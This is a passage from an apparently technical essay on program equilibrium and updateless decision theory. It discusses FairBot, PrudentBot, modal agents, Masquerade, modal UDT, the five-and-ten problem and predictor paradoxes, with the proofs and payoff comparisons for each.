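Neither test therefore depends on whether the opponent cares about its payoff. FairBot is itself indifferent to its payoff. It cooperates with another FairBot because it can prove that the other will cooperate, and it would cooperate with a maximiser on the same grounds. It defects against a player that tosses a coin, because it cannot prove that the coin will land on "cooperate". It would also defect against a player that was certain to cooperate but whose code it could not read. FairBot defects whenever it lacks a proof of cooperation,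 whereas an updateless agent would judge the coin-tosser by its probability of cooperating.

The programs' own payoffs don't affect their moves either, though they matter to the person choosing which program to submit. Suppose the row player's payoff for defecting alone is only 1, as in the modified game described earlier. PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot and gets 1, while FairBot cooperates and gets 2, so someone who expected to meet CooperateBot in that game should submit FairBot.

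The opponent's payoffs matter in a similar way when someone chooses which program to submit against FairBot. FairBot gives that person a reason to submit a program that provably cooperates, but only if they care whether they get 2 or 1. If they do not care and submit DefectBot, FairBot gets 1, the most any program can get against DefectBot.

### Modal agents and the limits of the proofs

Barasz and colleagues proved their results for a whole class of programs, which they call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements concern what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. If Z is the opponent, the rules for FairBot and PrudentBot are

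FairBot cooperates with Z ↔ □(Z cooperates with FairBot)

PrudentBot cooperates with Z ↔ □(Z cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, Z defects against DefectBot).

The second half of PrudentBot's rule expresses its test in PA+1 as a claim about proofs in PA. When the rules of two modal agents are written in this form, a theorem about self-referential formulas guarantees that the rules have exactly one solution, which a computer can find. Two of the researchers wrote a program that checked the results this way.

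A modal agent responds only to its opponent's behaviour, so it makes the same move against two programs that provably always act alike, even if their texts differ. Its cooperation is robust in this sense. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against an equivalent program with a different text.

Barasz and colleagues also proved that a modal agent cannot cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot unless, like PrudentBot, it checks how its opponent plays against a third program. Suppose that a modal agent considers only how its opponent plays against it, and that PA proves the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

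PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and it is hard to say what the best would be. For any two modal agents that do not always play alike, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Arbital's *Modal combat* claims that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, but this is true only against opponents like those in the table. It is false against a program that cooperates with anyone it can prove cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot does cooperate with CooperateBot, so it and this program cooperate and FairBot gets 2, whereas PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so both programs defect and PrudentBot gets 1. This opponent resembles the discerning players who punish anyone that exploits a rock, and PrudentBot would keep exploiting rocks however many such players there were.

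TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. A program must therefore accept a payoff of 0 against DefectBot to have any chance of getting more than 1 against TrollBot.

The strength of an agent's proof system also limits which programs it can cooperate with. WaitFairBot is a family of programs similar to FairBot, and proving that later members cooperate requires stronger and stronger systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with members far enough along in the family. PrudentBot could cooperate with more programs if it used a stronger system for its second test, but no single system would be strong enough for the whole family.

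Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot might be good enough in practice, because they did not expect opponents like TrollBot to arise naturally. They left open whether anyone could formalise that judgement. A later commenter on the Arbital page concluded that there was probably no deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents.

Barasz and colleagues were also cautious about applying their results. The theorems assume that each program receives a perfectly reliable copy of the other's source code and can carry out extremely long computations. They saw only the slightest analogy between what their programs do and people's sometimes impressive ability to read each other. Governments and corporations may be closer to such programs, but applying the results to them would not be straightforward either. The results also do not solve bargaining problems, and with three or more players the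 programs might have to deal with coalitions.

### Searches that end

FairBot as described so far cannot always finish running, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof, and an unlimited search that found nothing would never end. Critch therefore studied FairBot_k, which considers only proofs of up to about k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

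If k is very small, FairBot_k defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, because even the simplest proof is too long. With a larger k, it cooperates with CooperateBot. Critch mainly asked whether two copies of FairBot_k would ever cooperate, since every step in the proof of Löb's theorem adds characters and the resulting proof might always be slightly too long to find.

He answered it with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system proves

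□ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is some threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k. FairBot satisfies the condition when p(k) is the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, because a proof of p(k) within the limit is exactly what makes it cooperate. Above the threshold, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The proof fits within the limit because one general argument of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k down. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing it takes 333 binary digits, while the programs can search proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

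Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its limit on proof length must increase with the length of the opponent's code according to a function G. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs with sufficiently high limits cooperate, even if their limits are different. The theorem does not cover PrudentBot, which needs more than a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

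Critch proved that a threshold exists but did not calculate it. Levine lists its size as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system, running the searches for specific pairs of programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Without such figures, nobody knows whether a FairBot with a practical limit would cooperate with its copy.

### Whether different designs cooperate

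Programs that are robust to changes in wording might still fail to cooperate with programs built on a different principle. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) tested four designs against each other, including FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, which is a weaker requirement than FairBot's.

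The fourth, ε-grounded FairBot, uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε it cooperates, and otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the random element prevents an endless regress, because each simulation has a chance ε of ending at once in cooperation. Each program above it then copies that move, up to the original two. If ε is 0.1, this takes ten runs on average.

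The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. With the usual payoffs, DefectBot gets 3 against ε-grounded FairBot with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. With Oesterheld's payoffs, the limit is 2/3.

FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, whether it acts at random or copies FairBot. Together these show that if ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable.

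PrudentBot needs an adjustment because ε-grounded FairBot does not always defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. For ε-grounded FairBot that probability is 1 − ε, so the two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only one time in ten. PrudentBot then averages 1.2, instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

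If θ is at most 1 − ε and ε is within its limit, every pair drawn from the four designs cooperates and forms a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them. Oesterheld's result means that programmers do not have to agree on one way to secure cooperation, though they may have to agree roughly on how much unconditional cooperation to tolerate. His proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, which he acknowledged matter more for PrudentBot than for FairBot.

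### Work since 2025

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check how programs with limited searches play against each other. If both of PrudentBot's tests have a limit of k symbols, its moves depend on an unsolved problem, which is whether a proof within that limit can show that another program's search of the same length fails. If such a proof exists, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and if not, it defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited searches "with the right parameters", which might still be true if the second test had a much higher limit than the first. The paper also settles what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Neither program refers to payoffs, so exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a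 proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since FairBot is unexploitable, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Other researchers have replaced proof with a language model's reading of the opponent's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models in such games. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model read an opponent's program, write one in reply and improve it using game results and software tests. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. But a model can misread code, so this method lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only an imperfect signal about which of eight programs they face. In one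 set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with under full information. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

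## What updateless decision theory adds to cooperation by proof

FairBot and PrudentBot each follow a fixed rule about which proofs to look for. An updateless agent has no such rule, so it must figure out which facts about its opponent matter. It needs a utility function and a prior over possible worlds, a policy that covers every observation, an account of what would follow from acts it will not perform, and a way to handle mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. These additions let a single agent play any game, but they are much harder to make precise than a search for proofs.

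### Payoffs and a prior

PrudentBot's tests refer to cooperation and defection, which don't exist in matching pennies. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents, whose moves depend only on what is provable, to arbitrary games. If two players submit such programs for matching pennies, there is no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their programs at random. For any finite set of these programs, another program beats all of them. However a player randomises, some finite set accounts for at least 99% of its choices, so the other player can submit a program that wins at least 99% of the time. Both players always have such a reply, but they can't both win 99% of the time, so at least one of them can always do better by switching. Equilibria do exist if the programs themselves can make random moves, but someone still has to design a program for each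 game.

UDT does not need a new rule for each game, because its utility function and world program describe the game. A prior and payoffs can also help to choose between proof-based programs. Suppose that a proportion r of opponents are CooperateBots, and a proportion s cooperate with any program they can prove cooperates with CooperateBot. The rest treat FairBot and PrudentBot alike. PrudentBot gets 1 more than FairBot from each opponent of the first kind and 1 less from each of the second. PrudentBot is therefore the better program to submit only if r is greater than s, and neither program can make that comparison itself.

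The drawback is that an updateless agent can choose badly if its prior is wrong. If it wrongly believes most strangers are copies of itself, it will cooperate with defectors and get 0. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it never gets less than 1.

### Masquerade

Patrick LaVictoire's Masquerade algorithm (2012) uses payoffs and proofs but has no prior over worlds. It receives the payoff matrix and the opponent's source code, and considers several simple programs, called masks. For each mask, it looks for a proof of what the mask and the opponent would do against each other. It picks the mask with the best payoff, then tries to prove that the opponent will treat Masquerade as it would treat that mask. If it succeeds, it copies the mask's move. Otherwise it defects. Without this check, an opponent could cooperate with the mask and defect against Masquerade.

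*Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* explains why the masks cannot all be constant strategies. An algorithm whose only masks are CooperateBot and DefectBot defects against both. Against its own copy, it would therefore get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both copies defect. Adding FairBot as a mask gives each copy a conditional strategy that the other will cooperate with.

With DefectBot and FairBot as masks, Masquerade makes sensible choices against the usual opponents. Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask gets 3 and the FairBot mask gets 2, so Masquerade defects. Against FairBot, the DefectBot mask gets 1 and the FairBot mask gets 2, so Masquerade copies the FairBot mask. Its final check then requires a proof that FairBot cooperates with Masquerade, while FairBot requires a proof that Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, and both proofs exist by Löb's theorem.

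LaVictoire found that his first version did not work. Before choosing the FairBot mask, Masquerade had to show that no other mask could exploit FairBot, and FairBot had to be able to reproduce this reasoning. But FairBot cannot prove that it is unexploitable unless its proof system is inconsistent. He repaired the algorithm by using fewer masks and by modifying FairBot to look for proofs of defection as well as cooperation. The programs now search PA, then PA+1, then PA+2 and so on, stopping at the first proof they find. Each system after PA assumes that the previous one is consistent. PA+4 proves that two copies of the repaired Masquerade cooperate.

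Unlike PrudentBot, Masquerade can adapt to changes in the payoffs because it reads them. If its payoff for defecting against a cooperator falls from 3 to 1, the FairBot mask does better against CooperateBot than the DefectBot mask, so Masquerade cooperates and gets 2.

Masquerade also has limitations that a more general theory should avoid. If its opponent is equally likely to be either of two programs, it has no way to average over them. Two similar algorithms that prefer different deals will reach no deal, even if both would accept a compromise. Masquerade's choice also depends only on how the opponent treats the masks. Suppose the opponent cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with this opponent and gets 2, although a program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against this opponent would get 3.

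A critic pointed out that some opponents might cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. LaVictoire was less concerned about these opponents because he did not think they were really trying to win according to their stipulated payoffs. He acknowledged that updateless decision theory has to take them into account, which he thought made the theory more confusing.

### A policy over observations

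PrudentBot reads one opponent's code and exploits that opponent if it is a CooperateBot. It cannot take into account that other players will reward it for giving up the extra point. An updateless agent can, because it compares complete policies, including the policy of cooperating with every CooperateBot. Comparing policies also allows it to pay Omega after losing a coin toss and to refuse a blackmailer who could have predicted its refusal.

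This is also the most disputed part of UDT, since it can require the agent to accept a guaranteed loss. FairBot avoids this dispute because it gives up nothing it could have had by defecting when it cooperates with another FairBot. If it defected, the other program would find no proof of its cooperation and would defect too.

The simplest proof-based versions of UDT leave out observations. They assume the agent knows the entire program describing its universe and only has to choose one action. In principle, the agent could search for proofs about each policy instead of each action, but it would have many more policies than actions to check.

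### Consequences as proofs

To choose an action or a policy, an agent has to know what would happen if it made choices that it may not make. Dai had left this to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings nobody had specified. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev replaced this intuition with a search for proofs, based on an idea he developed with Nesov.

In this model, the universe is a program U that returns a utility and contains the agent, A, as a subprogram. The agent has the source code of both programs and can use an oracle to check whether any given statement is provable in PA. The agent follows three steps.

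1. If PA proves that A does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U returns u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

If it finds no such proof for one of the actions, it gives up.

FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent's move, whereas Slepnev's agent searches for proofs about what its own action implies. CIMCIC also searches for a proof about its own action, cooperating if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's, but this rule is specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

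In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to determine whether to fill the opaque box and again to find out which boxes A takes. PA can prove from U's code that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so the agent takes one box. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, PA proves that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2 and defecting to a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates.

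Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. If the universe contains a program whose code differs from A's, but PA proves that the two always return the same output, the agent can derive the same consequences as before.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent never acts on the first of its three steps if PA proves only true statements. The step prevents a mistake that can arise because "if P, then Q" is true in logic whenever P is false. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, it also proves that taking that action would lead to $0, or to any other amount.

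*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how such a proof can lead an agent to take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose the agent skips the first step and uses the first payoff it can prove for each action. For the ten-dollar option, it checks a payoff of $0 before $10, and PA can verify this order.

1. PA proves "if A takes the five, it gets $5", and A finds this proof.
2. Suppose PA also proves that A takes the five. PA then proves that A does not take the ten.
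3. It follows that PA proves "if A takes the ten, it gets $0", because the first half of this statement is false.
4. A finds this proof before the correct one, compares $5 with $0, and takes the five.
5. PA can carry out steps 2 to 4 itself, so it proves "if it is provable that A takes the five, then A takes the five". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A takes the five.

Since PA proves only true statements, the agent takes the five. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" is also true in the logical sense, because the agent does not take the ten. FairBots cooperate through the same kind of self-fulfilling proof, but here the agent ends up with the worse of two options.

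Slepnev's first step, proposed by Nesov and known as "playing chicken with the universe", prevents this. If PA proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would take it at once, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it cannot prove that the agent will avoid either option, and the derivation above fails. We can still tell that the agent takes the ten, but only by assuming that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

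Benson-Tilsen considers this repair unsatisfying. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. If such an agent gives one of its own actions a probability of zero, the expected utility given that action is undefined. A rule of immediately taking any such action might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

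But some such rule may be unavoidable. Benson-Tilsen worked out how a simple proof-searching agent behaves for every order in which it might check the possible payoffs. Only an order that begins with the highest possible payoff for every action guarantees the best result. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because any action the agent provably would not take would immediately appear to have the highest payoff.

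### Modal UDT

A later version, modal UDT, builds this protection into its search. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions and takes the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome. If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate agents that use an oracle into formulas about provability, the form in which Barasz and colleagues analysed FairBot and PrudentBot.

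In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT considers the $10 outcome first and finds a proof that taking the ten leads to it. It cannot be misled by a proof that taking the five leads to $10. If PA proved that, modal UDT would take the five and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* makes the same point about agents that search for a guaranteed minimum. If a sound system proves that an action leads to at least u, and the agent takes that action, the agent gets at least u.

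Soundness ensures that the agent receives the payoff it has proved, but not that it finds the best action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 2 always pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

PA is presumably consistent, so action 1 would yield 10. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent settles for 5. PA even proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. To take action 1, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. PA could then prove its own consistency, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent, and in that case action 1 yields 0. This implication is provable but is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent took action 1.

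### The optimality result

An agent that used PA+1 would handle this example correctly, since PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent. A theorem generalises this to "provably extensional" problems, in which any two agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. For every such problem, there are true axioms that, when added, enable modal UDT to get the best outcome available to any agent.

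*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision procedure in the same logical framework, if modal UDT's axioms are true and allow it to prove what the other procedure does and what outcome it gets. By the time modal UDT reaches that outcome in its search, it can prove that the other procedure's action leads there. It therefore either takes an action that leads to that outcome or has already found one that leads to a better outcome. According to a comment on the proof, the extra axioms do not have to be tailored to the problem, because it is enough to assume that PA is consistent, that PA with this assumption is consistent, and so on for enough steps.

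The theorem does not identify one version of modal UDT that is best for every problem. For any version, someone could design a problem that rewards only agents whose action differs from the one this version takes. The payoff still depends only on the action, so the problem is provably extensional, but this version is bound to fail.

The theorem also covers only problems in which the universe runs the agent, not those in which something in the universe tries to prove what the agent will do. Suppose one universe gives a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent chooses A, and another if and only if PA proves that it chooses B. Always choosing A succeeds in the first and always choosing B succeeds in the second, but no modal agent succeeds in both.

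A modal agent's choice depends only on what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, so the agent would make the same choice in both universes. PA can prove this. To succeed in both, the agent would need PA to prove that it chooses A in one and B in the other. PA could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### Against the usual opponents

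The optimality theorem applies to CooperateBot and DefectBot because their moves never depend on a prediction of the agent. Modal UDT defects against both. Against an exact copy of itself, it can prove that it and the copy will make the same move, so it cooperates.

A game against FairBot, however, has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. Researchers who programmed modal UDT and tested it on this version found that it took its default action. They had expected something else because of a mistake in an earlier whiteboard proof.

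If modal UDT's default is to defect, it and FairBot both defect. If its default is to cooperate, it does so only after its search has failed. PA cannot prove that such a search fails, so FairBot finds no proof that modal UDT cooperates, and defects.

The table shows each program's payoff in the usual game. Masquerade's result against FairBot is for the modified FairBot that LaVictoire used.

| Opponent | PrudentBot | Masquerade | Modal UDT using PA |
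|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 1 or 0, depending on its default |
| **Exact copy** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The more general agent therefore does worse against FairBot than programs designed for this game. Cooperation between two modal UDT agents also depends on a proof that they will make the same move, which may not exist if one agent searches through its proofs in a different order from the other. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one contributor considered agents with different algorithms a moderately difficult problem, and agents with different payoffs a very difficult one that nobody knew how to start on.

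### Predicting the predictor

An agent may do worse because it can reason better than its predictor. In 2011, Slepnev posed a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor cannot run the agent's code to the end, but it can prove simple facts about the code. The agent can work out exactly what the predictor will do.

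If the agent calculates that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it can prove that taking one box leads to $0 and taking both leads to $1,000. If it calculates that the predictor expects it to take one box, it can prove that taking one leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,001,000. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000.

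The agent's proofs are correct, but they treat the prediction as fixed even though the predictor made it by reasoning about how the agent would respond. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that in two formal versions of the problem, the agent's proof system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, which might excuse taking both boxes. The paper still calls it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $0 but cannot prove that it leads to $1,000,000.

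A stronger predictor does not always solve the problem. Escalating modal UDT uses a stronger proof system at each stage of its search, so that later stages can assume the earlier systems were consistent. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that even a predictor with a strong proof system cannot always work out what this agent will do. When such a predictor is involved, an agent that always takes the same action can do better than escalating modal UDT.

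The problem also arises in Chicken, a game without boxes. In a discussion of UDT and Chicken, one person asked what a human should do against an updateless agent that can simulate the human's reasoning. The human can go straight, expecting the agent to prove this and swerve, so the agent's greater computing power works to the human's advantage.

### Being updateless about mathematics

Logical updatelessness would extend UDT from observations to calculations. An agent that has proved what its predictor or opponent will do would still consider which policy would have been best before it found the proof, rather than treat the result as fixed.

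In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent might choose its policy while still uncertain about the prediction. If it thinks the prediction will match its policy with probability a, committing to take one box is better when a is greater than 0.5005, the threshold from ordinary Newcomb's problem. It can then calculate the prediction without changing its policy.

An updateless agent needs a suitable prior over mathematical facts. The prior must give both predictions some probability, even though one is mathematically impossible because the predictor's code already determines its output. It must also represent the prediction as depending on the agent's policy. If the agent starts by treating the prediction and its policy as unrelated, it will commit to taking both boxes, and being updateless will not help.

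Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this difficulty shows UDT to be wrong "in spirit rather than only in detail". Under UDT, an agent should choose its policy before learning anything, but thinking about a problem is itself a way of learning. An agent that thinks too briefly has poor beliefs about mathematics. Demski considered logical induction the best available theory for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, but it guarantees almost nothing about how good its early probabilities are.

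He thought UDT's difficulties with other agents had a similar source. Two updateless agents must each choose a policy without seeing the other's, and they cannot learn from experience which of several equilibria they are in. Each would like to settle its policy before the other does, which leads back to commitment races. Demski compares the situation to moral theories in which people agree on principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. A single agent can reasonably assume that its later selves share its prior, but separate agents may have different priors and so may not be behind the same veil.

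Demski suspects that agents can reach cooperative equilibria only by learning, and he finds a hint of this even in FairBot. Researchers can calculate a modal agent's behaviour in rounds, counting a statement as provable in each round if it was true in every earlier one. FairBot then cooperates in the first round and continues to cooperate as long as its opponent always has. Against DefectBot, it cooperates once and defects from then on. This is the Grim Trigger strategy from repeated games. The rounds are only a method of calculation, since the programs play once, and Demski offers the analogy as an intuition, not a proof.

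One respondent accepted that there is no best player for games with several agents, because the best way to play depends on who else exists. He still thought UDT solved part of the problem and that researchers should try to extend that part.

### Choosing when to stop thinking

Demski discusses two related remedies. In policy selection, the agent thinks for a short, fixed time and then chooses a policy, which may be to wait until it has thought for longer. UDT 2 represents policies as programs and lets the agent decide for itself how long to think before choosing one. Either method could solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem if the agent chose its policy after understanding the link between its policy and the prediction, but before working out the prediction.

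It is hard to know when that moment has come, for the same reason that Kokotajlo found it hard to say how much an agent's imagined earlier self should know. The agent's early beliefs can be wrong about some things, but they must at least reflect how unreliable they are. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists several later discussions of the problem, including Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. By 2019 he described policy selection as a compromise that did roughly what UDT was supposed to do, but without the clarity he had hoped for.

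Demski was drawn to the compromise mentioned earlier, in which an agent is updateless about observations but not about calculations, though he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. He suggested that an agent might instead learn when to be updateless, and so gradually reach the behaviour that UDT tries to produce from a fixed prior. He did not know whether this would help different agents coordinate. He later took a similar approach in defending open-minded updatelessness, which allows an agent to revise its prior when it discovers new possibilities.

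### Generality and guarantees

FairBot's guarantees cover a much narrower range of problems than UDT is meant for, but they hold even when nobody has prior beliefs about the opponent. The strongest theorem about UDT covers an agent that knows the entire program that contains it and faces no opponent that tries to prove what it will do. Outside those conditions, the case for UDT depends mostly on examples where the other players' responses are specified in advance.

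The proof-based approach also becomes less attractive in more complicated games. A commenter on *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* thought the approach was losing favour to logical induction, partly because of the difficulties the post had identified. Logical induction is better suited to uncertain agents, but it has not yet produced a counterpart to the simple proof that two independently written FairBots will cooperate.

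An updateless agent can sometimes use cooperation by proof as well. If it knows in advance that programs will play the Prisoner's Dilemma and read each other's code, it can use its prior and its utility function to choose which program to submit. If it expects to meet mostly FairBots, it should submit PrudentBot, which would get 2 from each, rather than modal UDT, which would get at most 1. The theorems about PrudentBot supply the predictions that UDT's own formula leaves to mathematical intuition. This works only if the agent learns of the game in time and its opponents can read what it submits. When Omega arrives unannounced and says that the coin has already landed tails, the agent can no longer submit a program and has to decide whether to pay.
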